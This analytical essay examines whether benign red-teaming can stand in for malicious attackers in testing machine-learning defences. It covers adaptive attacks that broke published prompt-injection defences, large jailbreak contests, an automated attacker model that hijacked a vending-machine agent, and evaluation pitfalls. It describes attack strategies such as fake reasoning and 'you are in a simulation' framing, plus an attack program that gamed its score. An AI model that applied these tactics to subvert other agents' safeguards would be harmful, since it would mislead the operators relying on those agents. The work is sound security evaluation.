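The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Apruzzese and colleagues say nobody can rule out that powerful attackers will turn to the models in future. 5stars217 says skilled groups may not need to compute gradients, because they can steal what they need. The two sides still disagree about how common skilled attacks on models are, and neither has a count of them.

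### Simple attackers, or simple attacks that are easy to find

Real attackers may mostly use simpler methods than researchers do, or they may use a wide range of methods and we only find the simple ones.

The best reason to believe that the attackers use simple methods is that sophisticated ones cost more. A phisher who gets enough passwords with a blurred logo has no reason to pay for expert help. This explanation also fits the criminals who ignored valuable models and mined cryptocurrency, and the lack of advanced data theft in Google's search even though attackers could have copied methods that researchers had already published.

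But the way researchers search also makes attackers' methods look simple. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections try to replace the model's task, but many of their search phrases were commands to do that. An injection that quietly gave an assistant false information would probably contain none of those phrases. The researchers acknowledge that their search would miss disguised wording, text in other languages and instructions inside images. A website can also show its injection only to AI agents and send a harmless page to everyone else, including the archive. Google's search started from familiar phrases too, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence of simple methods than it seems.

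The argument from cost also holds only while simple attacks succeed. They succeeded often enough against the phishing detector in 2022, but the injections that Khodayari and colleagues tested rarely worked on the commercial models, even in a simple summarising task. An attacker who wants to make money from such models will have to improve the attack, find a weaker target or give up. The scam page with 24 attempts may be an early example of an attacker trying to improve the attack.

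Skilled attacks are also becoming easier to carry out. In 2022, Konstantin Berlin of Sophos thought that building the attack tool took the most work, and AI can now do much of this kind of engineering. Google's May report describes criminals who planned to exploit a previously unknown software flaw widely, and Google is highly confident that an AI model helped them find and exploit it. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports another case from Google's research, in which attackers' AI agents broke into a cloud system and then planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details in under six hours. By November 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompting to groups of autonomous agents. These were mostly attacks on ordinary software, but an agent that can write such tools could probably also build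 a copy of a phishing detector and practise on it. A 2022 survey of attackers' habits may therefore be out of date.

Both explanations can be partly true, and either one supports step 2 of the argument, that benign and malicious attackers try different things. If attackers really do use simple methods, many academic tests leave out attacks like blurred logos and concentrate on changes that few criminals would bother to make. If we only find the simple attacks, nobody knows how closely the skilled attacks resemble the tests.

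Which explanation matters more depends on what a company has to lose. A spam filter mainly faces large numbers of ordinary attackers, so the most common tricks are a good place to start. A bank could lose £100 to each of 1,000 crude attacks and £1 million to a single skilled one. The skilled attack would be about 0.1% of the total but would cause ten times the combined loss from the others.

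## Whether strong simulated attacks can replace malicious experience

A defender may not need to know what criminals do. Cryptographers call a cipher secure if nobody with a given amount of computing power could break it, whoever the attacker is. They also assume that the attacker knows exactly how the cipher works, a tradition that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers. If researchers could test machine-learning defences to this standard, the shortage of recorded malicious attacks would hardly matter.

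People who reason this way can accept that benign testers and malicious attackers try different things, because they consider the difference harmless as long as the testers' best attack works at least as well as any criminal's.

### The worst-case argument

Let *R* be the set of attacks that a real attacker could carry out, *T* the set that the tester could carry out, and *s*(*a*) the probability that attack *a* succeeds. The argument has two premises:

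1. Coverage: every attack in *R* is also in *T*.
2. Search: the tester finds an attack *t* in *T* such that *s*(*t*) ≥ *s*(*a*) for every attack *a* in *T*.

It follows that *s*(*t*) ≥ *s*(*a*) for every attack *a* in *R*, so the tester's success rate is at least as high as the real attacker's, regardless of motive.

In the invented phishing filter example, researchers who never changed a page's pictures reported a 2.9% success rate, while criminals achieved 43.2%. Researchers who could change pictures and looked for the filter's weakest point would have reported 60%. No mix of attacks could do better, so these researchers wouldn't have needed to know which kinds of attack criminals prefer.

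As with the Air Force's tiger teams, a tester's limits matter only when the attack fails. The failure may mean that the defence is strong, but the tester may also have lacked a method that criminals have, or overlooked one that would have worked.

### Twelve defences and one loop

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried to make the search for attacks as strong as they could. They tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Defences of this kind usually get such low rates against a static test set or a general-purpose attack program not adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence. They assumed an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power, because they wanted to learn whether each defence could be broken,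 not how many resources that would take.

All the researchers' attacks follow one loop. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores how close each came to working, selects the most promising and updates the method for making the next batch. The researchers ran four versions of this loop.

The gradient version uses a model's weights to calculate which fragments of text to swap. Gradient methods work well on images but are unreliable on text, because a word can't change by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. Nasr and colleagues used the gradient version against only one defence.

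In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model writes an attack, receives the target's reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. It runs 32 such sessions for each target, and training then adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attacks more likely. The model also receives the methods section of the paper that proposed the defence.

The search version keeps the attacking model's weights fixed. It stores a pool of past attempts, has a language model write variations on some of them, and has another model rate the results from 1 to 10. The scale helps because nearly every early attempt fails, and a yes or no wouldn't show which failures came close. The pool keeps the best attack of each length and degree of novelty so that one successful trick doesn't crowd out the others.

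People are the fourth version. They write something, watch what happens and rewrite it.

| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defences) | Extra instructions keep the model on its real task or tell it to refuse | Over 95% |
| Training (3) | The model learns from examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering (4) | A separate model screens inputs or outputs | Over 90% for three, 71% for one |
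| Secret knowledge (2) | A hidden check reveals whether an input has hijacked the model | 95% for one; the other did no better than having no defence |

The search program sometimes succeeded far more often than static attacks. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, a static attack succeeded in 2% of cases and the search program in 96%. Against Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text so that the model pays more attention to it, the static success rate was as low as 1%, but the search program reached 99% on the same model.

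These figures depend a good deal on which model the defence protects. The 1% for Spotlighting came from combining it with MetaSecAlign. When Spotlighting protected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same static attack worked 28% of the time. When it protected OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the search program succeeded only 47% of the time, far below the headline figure. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger budget would raise that number, but they didn't test this. GPT-5 Mini with no added defence had a static rate of 0%, so a static test could not have distinguished it from a perfectly secure model, yet the search program beat it in 75% of cases.

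Results against MELON, one of the defences, give a rough measure of how much an attacker gains from knowing a defence's design. MELON runs an AI agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise what it has read. If the agent takes the same actions both times, MELON flags them as coming from instructions hidden in the material. On one model, the search program succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without being told how it works. With full knowledge of the method, it succeeded 95% of the time by writing instructions that applied only on the first run. A tester with only an outsider's knowledge would therefore have understated the risk from an attacker who had read the paper.

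### Five hundred people and a text box

For the human version of the loop, Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, including $8,000 for the winner. Contestants had to hide instructions in material that an AI agent would read while doing a simulated office task. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. Nobody told them whether a defence was present, but they beat every challenge.

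The contestants and the search program had 29 scenarios in common, each a combination of task, model and defence. The program succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario, while the contestants together succeeded in all of them.

The combined human score counted a scenario as beaten if any one person succeeded. Suppose each person who tries a scenario has only a 10% chance of beating it. If 50 people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. The program attempted each scenario only once. If a second attempt had an independent 69% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the two succeeded would be 1 − 0.31², or about 90%. The true gain would be smaller, since the program will often fail again on a scenario it has already failed, but Nasr and colleagues expect that more runs would help considerably.

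Individuals did much worse than the crowd. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two more scenarios than the program, and the program beat the other two people.

As far as anyone knows, all of these people were benign testers, yet they broke defences that had looked nearly perfect in their developers' own tests. This suggests that much of what was missing from those tests was a larger number of testers, variety and rewards, which an exercise can provide without malicious attackers. Nobody ran the same contest without prizes or with only ten people, so it is unclear how much each factor contributed. The testers scored 100% on those 29 scenarios, so malicious attackers couldn't have scored higher.

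The rewards pushed contestants toward short attacks. They lost points for every fragment of text they used, and the shortest working attack on each challenge won $200. A criminal has little reason to care about length, but the difference doesn't seem to have mattered here, because every challenge had a short enough attack.

### Attackers who ignore the rules

The contestants could only put text in a slot that the organisers had chosen. If real attackers can do something else, the coverage premise is false, and even a perfect search provides no evidence about the attacks it left out.

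*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) made this case against earlier research. It found well over fifty papers on defending image classifiers that all used more or less the same rules. The attacker starts from a randomly chosen image and may change it, as long as the size of the change stays below a small limit. The usual justification is that people won't notice such a change.

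Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a compelling example of a real product or service where an attacker would have to obey these rules. The papers often mentioned an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars don't recognise it. Such an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. People who illegally stream boxing matches have to get past software that recognises copyrighted video, but they can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will accept a slightly worse picture to avoid paying.

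The mathematical limit doesn't match what people notice. Moving an image one pixel to the left is nearly invisible, but it changes so many pixel values that it usually exceeds the limit.

Some defences may make a model easier to attack. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many of the defences they reviewed made models err more often on such inputs. Suppose a defence raises a model's error rate from 1% to 5%. An attacker who submits 50 unaltered images then has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of finding at least one error, up from 39%. A paper that tested the defence only against small changes to images could still report it as an improvement. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture contains a hot dog, did roughly this for fun, and fooled the app with a granola bar, a traffic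 cone and a dachshund in a costume.

None of this refutes the logic of the worst-case argument, since a tester can widen *T* to include knocking over the sign. But someone has to think of that attack first, which takes more than the skill and computing power that went into those fifty papers. Phishers had thought of blurring logos long before, because they never worked under the researchers' rules.

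Tests of AI agents have a similar problem. OpenAI reports that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found ordinary software flaws in one of OpenAI's agent products. At first CAISI thought the product's security measures made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a prompt injection, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the agent's user on other websites. A contest that lets people change only the text of one email would not have found this attack, however many people entered.

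CAISI's testers were also benign. Going beyond the usual rules seems to require wide expertise and permission to use it, more than a wish to do harm. But permission can't cover every attack. A bank's red team still can't bribe an analyst, for example, so that attack remains in *R* but not in *T*.

### Searches that stop too early

The search premise requires the best attack, but testers can almost never prove they have found it. If the best attack in *T* would succeed 90% of the time and the tester finds one that succeeds 30% of the time, the tester reports 30%. The reported rate is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, but readers of a security paper want an upper limit. Gilmer and colleagues call such results potentially "loose bounds (in the wrong direction)". Even under the simple rule about small changes, computing the true worst case is NP-hard in general, so no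 known method is fast in every case.

A simulated attack is weaker than it should be if it succeeds less often than an attack with less access to the model. An attacker with more access can always ignore the extra access and behave like the weaker one, so the stronger attacker's best result can't be worse. Suppose a paper reports that attackers who know the model's weights succeed 20% of the time and attackers who don't know them succeed 35% of the time. The true figure for the first group must be at least 35%, so the test missed some successful attacks. Gilmer and colleagues call this pattern hardness inversion and found worrying examples in published work. A paper that doesn't show this pattern may still have a weak search, since both attacks could fall short of their best possible results.

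When Nasr and colleagues tested attacks on filters, their search program beat fewer scenarios than the contestants did, even though it received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, a score the contestants could not see. This is close to an inversion but not a strict one, because the contestants together had more attempts. It still shows that 69% was not the worst possible result.

A program can also optimize for the wrong goal. In one experiment, the attacker had to make a model print a particular phrase. The reinforcement-learning program learned to repeat the phrase many times, which raised its score because language models tend to continue repetitions. It did this without learning much about the defence. People also pursue the score, as the phishing contestants did when they saved queries, but a program can do it thousands of times before anybody looks.

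### What the big contests measured

Other public contests have tested the search premise, one of them with far more people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest on AI agents that the security company Gray Swan ran in the spring of 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another that Gray Swan held later that year, limited to instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages.

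| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |

Contestants broke every model in both contests. In the later contest, the share of attempts that worked ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

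Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which harmful action to trigger, whereas a real attacker would usually have to find these things out. They are right that contestants had this advantage, but the 0.5% is an average over about 12,000 attempts on that one model, including the clumsy ones, so it is not a worst case.

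About one in 200 attack attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 worked, but contestants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted (35%). When the organisers reran successful attacks on the models they had originally worked against, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. The worst-case argument concerns an attacker who already has one of those attacks, and whose chance of success is therefore closer to one in two than one in 200.

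The source of the attacks mattered even more. The organisers tried 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, and they worked between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A company that tested its model only with attacks that had worked on weaker ones could easily see none succeed, even if other attacks would.

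A few people also supplied a surprising share of the best ideas. One contestant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks, telling the model that it was inside a simulation, and this group worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three other groups of widely useful attacks each had a single inventor.

This may be the main reason that having more participants helps. Suppose one person in 200 has the talent to invent such an attack. A red team of five then has about a 2.5% chance of including one, and a contest with 464 participants has about a 90% chance. The contest improves the odds of including a talented person without making anybody more skilled, but it does little to attract talented people who would rather sell an attack than enter it.

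Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts throughout the later contest. This could mean that many good attacks remained undiscovered, or that contestants were submitting slight variations on attacks they already had. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. The number of successes is therefore a poor measure of how much of *T* a contest has covered.

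However, repetition among attacks can help testers. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes 1,433 winning attacks from a contest that the company ran with the University of California, Berkeley. Essentially the same trick got a false manager's approval past an expenses assistant and made a supply agent order fifty times too much stock. If many attacks reduce to a few tricks, testers can find the weakness a criminal would exploit without simulating the criminal's exact scenario.

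### Whether programs have caught up with people

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues concluded that testers couldn't yet rely on automated attacks alone. Nine months later, OpenAI reported almost the opposite about *GPT-Red*, a program it trained to attack AI agents. In a test against OpenAI's GPT-5.1, using a copy of the scenarios from Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

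Comparing that 13% with the earlier 100% doesn't show that people had got worse. The 100% counted a scenario as beaten if anybody beat it, but the paper on *GPT-Red* presents its comparison as one of average success rates, so the 13% probably reflects how a typical recorded human attack fared and not what the best person could do. The program had also practised on a range of OpenAI's earlier models, whereas contestants had to spread their efforts over 13 models whose names they didn't know.

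Even so, the improvement looks real. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched the human average when it had to submit an attack without practising. It did much better when it could practise on the target, and the specially trained program did better still. OpenAI also tested the program against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, the program got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

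The program's most celebrated discovery is less impressive as evidence of originality, because people found it first. OpenAI describes a novel class of attack in which text imitates the target's own private reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's conclusion as one it has already reached. Zou and colleagues had listed the same idea among the common strategies in the spring 2025 contest, and Dziemian and colleagues found that it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies they identified. The program may well have found it independently, which is still useful.

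OpenAI then used the program's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the contest scenarios, fewer than 4% of the program's new attempts worked on GPT-5.6, and the recorded human attacks all failed. The human attacks were a weak test because they were a fixed set, written months earlier against other models. The program's low success rate mostly shows that the training worked, since GPT-5.6 had trained against the same program. OpenAI also held back some especially strong attacks, and some whole types of task, from the training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these held-out attacks, depending on the set.

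In early experiments, the program's developers trained attackers against a single defending model, and the attackers often settled on one narrow kind of attack. Their attacks became more varied when they faced many defenders with different weaknesses. Something similar seems to have happened in the human contests, where different people brought different ideas. In both cases the organisers had to arrange for variety, but they did not need real malicious attackers to get it.

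The evidence up to late 2026 suggests that programs now match or beat most people at finding wording that works in a given scenario, but there is much less evidence that they can invent the scenario. *GPT-Red* notes that people may find situations or classes of attack that the program doesn't consider, and that the program has had less training on long conversations, images and jailbreaks. Companies still pay people to look for attacks. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prize money for attacks on AI agents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a three-week contest that Reflection is helping to fund, on agent software that customers use. Contestants should have a wider range of moves than filling a slot in a simulated email, though they will still have to stay within the rules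 of a bounty.

### A ceiling is not a forecast

If a tester did satisfy both premises, the result would be a ceiling on how often a real attack could succeed. For most of the 12 defences, that ceiling is now close to 100%. A company can learn from this that a determined expert could get in, but not how many are trying.

For example, skilled attackers might beat each of two filters 95% of the time, so the filters would score equally on a worst-case test. But if a company receives 10,000 crude attacks a year, and one filter stops 90% of them while the other stops 20%, then 1,000 get through the first and 8,000 through the second. Nasr and colleagues also say that filters can still be useful against unsophisticated attackers, even though their own attacks got past every one.

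Knowing the worst an attacker could do may be enough for a company that could lose everything to a single intrusion. A company that faces thousands of small frauds also needs to know which attacks are common, and testers can't learn that by attacking the system harder.

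## What a state-of-the-art claim for a defence means

A company that buys a defence rarely tests it against the strongest possible attack. It usually relies on someone else's description, and vendors and researchers often call a defence "state of the art". The phrase can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

In a research paper, "state of the art" usually means the best score in published tests. A buyer is more likely to understand it as the best protection available. In law, it tends to mean good practice that the field generally accepts. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, providers of high-risk AI systems must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art when they meet the Act's requirements, which include resilience against outsiders who try to alter how a system behaves.

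### From a test score to a compliance file

Suppose researchers report that their fraud filter let through fewer attacks than nine others on the same static test set. A vendor builds the filter into a product and advertises "state-of-the-art protection". A bank's security manager concludes that no other product on sale would protect the bank better, and the bank's lawyer writes in a compliance file that its defences meet the state of the art. Nobody has lied, but the only evidence for any of these claims is one test comparing ten filters.

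The security manager's inference is weak because the best protection may be something other than a filter, such as a limit on payments to new recipients. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), a review from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, concluded that adaptive attackers may get around any single published defence designed for AI. It therefore recommended combining measures at several levels to reach even a minimum standard of security. A ranking of single defences doesn't show which combination works best, and the top-ranked filter may block so many legitimate payments that the bank switches it off.

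The lawyer's inference has a different problem. A filter can hold the record a month after publication, when too few people have used it for the field to have accepted it as good practice. Access control is generally accepted practice, but it isn't a filter and so will never top a table of filters. The AI Act also applies the phrase to how the most capable general-purpose models are evaluated, requiring methods that reflect the state of the art and include adversarial testing. A company could meet that requirement and find that its defences are poor.

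### What a test can measure

Let *K* be the set of attacks that testers tried, and *F* the set of all feasible attacks, including those nobody has thought of. Let *s*(*a*, *D*) be the success rate of attack *a* against defence *D*. We can then define two kinds of weakness:

- Measured weakness, *M*(*D*), is the highest *s*(*a*, *D*) for any attack *a* in *K*.
- True weakness, *W*(*D*), is the highest *s*(*a*, *D*) for any attack *a* in *F*.

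Every attack in *K* is also in *F*, so *M*(*D*) ≤ *W*(*D*). If testers add an attack *b*, the measured weakness becomes the larger of *M*(*D*) and *s*(*b*, *D*), so it can't fall.

The figures in this table are invented.

| | Best known attack | Untried attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defence X | 2% | 60% |
| Defence Y | 5% | 10% |

Defence X is state of the art as long as testers use only known attacks. When someone tries a new attack, X's measured weakness rises to 60% and Defence Y's to 10%, so the ranking reverses although neither defence has changed. Another new attack could reverse the ranking again.

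To prove that defence X is stronger than defence Y, we would need an upper limit on X's true weakness that is below a lower limit on Y's. Tests provide only lower limits. A large gap between two test results may still be good evidence if skilled people tried equally hard to break both defences, but X's designers have little reason to spend a month trying to break it.

Many papers report the average success rate over several attacks instead of the highest, and testers can lower an average by adding weak attacks. Suppose one attack beats a defence 60% of the time and nine others each beat it 2% of the time. The average is (60% + 9 × 2%) / 10, or 7.8%, but an attacker who uses the first attack still succeeds 60% of the time.

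Even the highest success rate of any single attack can understate how often a defence can be beaten. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends running many attacks and counting the best one for each image. If one attack fools a model on images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another fools it on images 41 to 90, each succeeds 50% of the time, but an attacker who can try both succeeds 90% of the time.

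### Three rounds of broken defences

Research on image classifiers has the best-documented history of defences that looked strong until they faced stronger attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, taken from seven recent papers, and got past all of them. Six were much less effective than believed, even against a strong general-purpose attack that took no account of the detector. Against attacks designed for each detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

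One of the ten defences gave the classifier an extra category for adversarial examples. It caught 98.5% of attacks by someone who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack program on the protected model, including the extra category, and succeeded every time with changes to the images only about 10% larger than before. The 98.5% figure was therefore accurate only for attacks that weren't designed to avoid the detector.

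The detector's performance also depended on the type of image. The 98.5% was measured on handwritten digits. On small colour photographs, when the detector caught 70% of attacks, it also flagged 40% of benign images, though its designers had never claimed that it would work on such photographs.

A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one leading conference, all of which were supposed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven of them relied on disrupting the attacker's gradient calculations. For example, a defence may round every pixel value before the image reaches the model. Small changes then have no calculable effect, so the attack program cannot work out which changes to make, but images that would fool the model still exist. Athalye and colleagues kept the rounding when they tested an image but replaced it with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient.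 With this and similar methods, they broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

One of these breaks reversed the ranking of two defences. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, like the mercury in a thermometer. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30%, while a model with adversarial training alone kept 47%. Adding the encoding had lowered accuracy because the model had trained against a weak attack. The original paper contained a clue that something was wrong. Images designed to fool a different model had already brought accuracy down to 67%, which meant that an attack with less access to the model had worked better than one with more.

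In another case, the designers of a defence that randomly resizes images dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried it out, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

Researchers responded to these results by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. Almost no defence papers included such a test in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them with existing techniques. Some of the designers' own adaptive tests were weak because they reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence. In others, the designers had given the attack program a poor measure of progress, so even a perfect search could have failed.

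Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences they studied. That conclusion looks less certain now that automated search has broken most of the 12 language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues tested in 2025.

This history may make defences look worse than they are. Researchers rarely publish failed attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random. The figure of seven out of nine is better evidence because Athalye and colleagues examined every defence at the conference that met their criteria. They couldn't refute the claims for the other two, which both used forms of adversarial training.

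*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in tests, but adds that it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and provides robustness that doesn't extend to other threat models. For example, a model that resists small changes to pixels may still fail on a rotated image. So even if adversarial training is the best-tested defence for images, it may not be the best protection for a particular product.

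### When two success rates can't be compared

The highest accuracy under attack that Athalye and colleagues report for the nine defences is 55%, for a defence they count as vulnerable. Adversarial training has 47%. The two figures are hard to compare because the 55% comes from handwritten digits, a much easier task than the colour photographs behind the 47%, and the tests measured changes to the images differently. Some of the attacks on the 55% defence also failed only because the defence worked imperfectly. Athalye and colleagues found that a perfect version would have had 0% accuracy.

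The size of the permitted changes also matters. Another of the nine defences kept 15% accuracy when attackers could change each pixel about half as much as in the test where adversarial training kept 47%. Adversarial training kept over 70% under this easier limit, so comparing 47% with 15% would understate the difference between the two defences.

The definition of a successful attack also varies between studies. In some, any wrong label counts, so an attack succeeds if it makes the model label a German shepherd as a Doberman. In others, the attacker has to make the model give one particular wrong label, which is harder. A defence can therefore have a lower attack success rate because its testers set the attackers a harder task.

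### Why language models make this worse

In tests of image classifiers, a label is usually right or wrong, and a number limits how much the attacker can change the image. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argued that research on language models has lost both advantages. People disagree about which answers are harmful, and attackers can usually write whatever they like. If an attacker types out a dangerous passage and asks a chatbot to repeat it, the chatbot may produce forbidden text without telling the attacker anything new.

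Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. According to Rando and colleagues, many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, which makes the success rate too high. An attack may also fool both the judge and the target, which makes the rate too low.

A defence may block harmful answers using the same judge that researchers later use to evaluate it. Suppose 100 attacks produce harmful answers, and the judge labels 70 of them as harmful. The defence blocks those 70. When the researchers evaluate the other 30, the judge labels them all as harmless, so the researchers report an attack success rate of 0% when the true rate is 30%.

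A model that refuses every request is safe by most measures of attack success, so researchers also have to check whether the defended model is still useful. This is harder for a chatbot than for a classifier, because people use chatbots for many different things. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so two teams that test the same chatbot a month apart may be testing different systems, and neither can go back to check whether the model changed.

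Rando and colleagues report a more optimistic view, that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks because the developer only has to stop one kind of behaviour, whatever the context. This is plausible for behaviour that is always wrong, but less so for security work, where the same code can help someone repair a server or break into it.

Even a careful study of many defences may not produce a ranking. Nasr and colleagues kept the set-up from each defence's original paper and warn that their figures aren't necessarily comparable across defences.

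### Claims for the best attack

Claims that an attack is the best have the same weakness, because they depend on which defences the researchers attacked. Suppose attack P beats an old defence 90% of the time and a new one 10% of the time, while attack Q beats the old one 70% of the time and the new one 60% of the time. Researchers who test only the old defence will conclude that P is the stronger attack. Anyone who then tests the new defence only with P will think it much safer than it is.

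The thirteen defences in Tramèr and colleagues' study are a real example, since each needed its own attack. Another is a 2026 attempt by Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI systems, to use a technique called Boundary Point Jailbreaking against Anthropic's safeguards. After about five days, the testers had got some answers to single questions but had not found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most or all of the forbidden tasks.

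Researchers need only one working attack to break a particular defence, so they don't have to rank attacks. They can quickly test whether an attack beats a given defence, but a claim that it is the best attack may turn out to be wrong as soon as someone builds another defence.

### What developers reported in 2026

Large AI companies publish model safety reports, often called system cards. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 described tests of safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 described further tests. Some testers attacked an older model, Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards.

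| Testers | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, June | Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bounty, June | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| UK AI Security Institute, June | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| 10a Labs, June | Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours | None |
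| Trajectory Labs, September | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No working attack from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs, September | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | None |

The public bounty's 100,000 attempts took 1,000 hours, or about 36 seconds each, so many were presumably quick variations. Anthropic notes that participants couldn't use highly automated attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might, and that the safeguards on Opus 4.8 weren't identical to those on Fable 5. The result is good evidence that people typing into that interface seldom got past the safeguards, but weaker evidence about a team with its own software and a month to work.

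The private bounty tested the right model, but with far fewer attempts. If the 2,000 submissions were a random sample of attacks, the lack of any successes would suggest a success rate below about 0.15%. But participants had to pass a verification check, so the submissions weren't a random sample of what criminals would try. The challenge was so hard that Anthropic began paying these testers by the hour to keep them interested. Hourly pay keeps people working after many failures, but it also makes their income depend less on success, which is one way they differ from thieves.

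Test results can depend heavily on who does the testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a working jailbreak for single questions within hours. According to SC Media, another partner found that Fable 5 complied with no single-turn requests about cyberattacks. The institute's testers hadn't reliably completed long attacks when Anthropic published the card, and they warned that the time they spent didn't measure how robust the safeguards were compared with others.

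Anthropic summed up the evidence by calling its cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. That is fair for the longer tasks but too strong for single questions. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic says it expects the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. That claim is more useful because it specifies the type of attacker and the length of the attack, so someone could prove it wrong.

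Anthropic disagrees with Athalye and colleagues about whether the time needed to break a defence should count towards its robustness. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds of computing to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Anthropic measures the effort and expertise that a jailbreak requires. This makes sense for an attacker who wants to make a profit, because five days of an expert's time is a real cost. But only the first attacker has to spend that time. If the expert sells the jailbreak to 500 people, each can use it in minutes.

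The June card also includes a comparison that is easier to interpret, in which an automated attacker with up to 400 turns completed 73% of a set of short tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. The attacker and the tasks were the same each time, so this is good evidence that the new safeguards are better against that attacker. SC Media quotes Anthropic describing tasks in its tests as mostly simple and unrepresentative of real cyber usage. If so, the 5% may overstate the danger, but the attacker's failure on the other 95% of tasks is also less reassuring.

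By September, Anthropic had removed two tasks from this kind of test, added seven and changed the grading, so the September figures aren't comparable with June's 5%. It also reran the older models, so readers can compare Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 in the September results.

The September card also says, "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak." Anthropic judges severity by how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can obtain it. A critical jailbreak would be universal, easy to use and easy to discover, on a model that adds a lot to attackers' abilities. So a universal jailbreak that one gang found and kept secret might not count as critical. These criteria make sense for estimating how many people could misuse a model, but they could understate the danger to a bank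 that the gang chose as its target.

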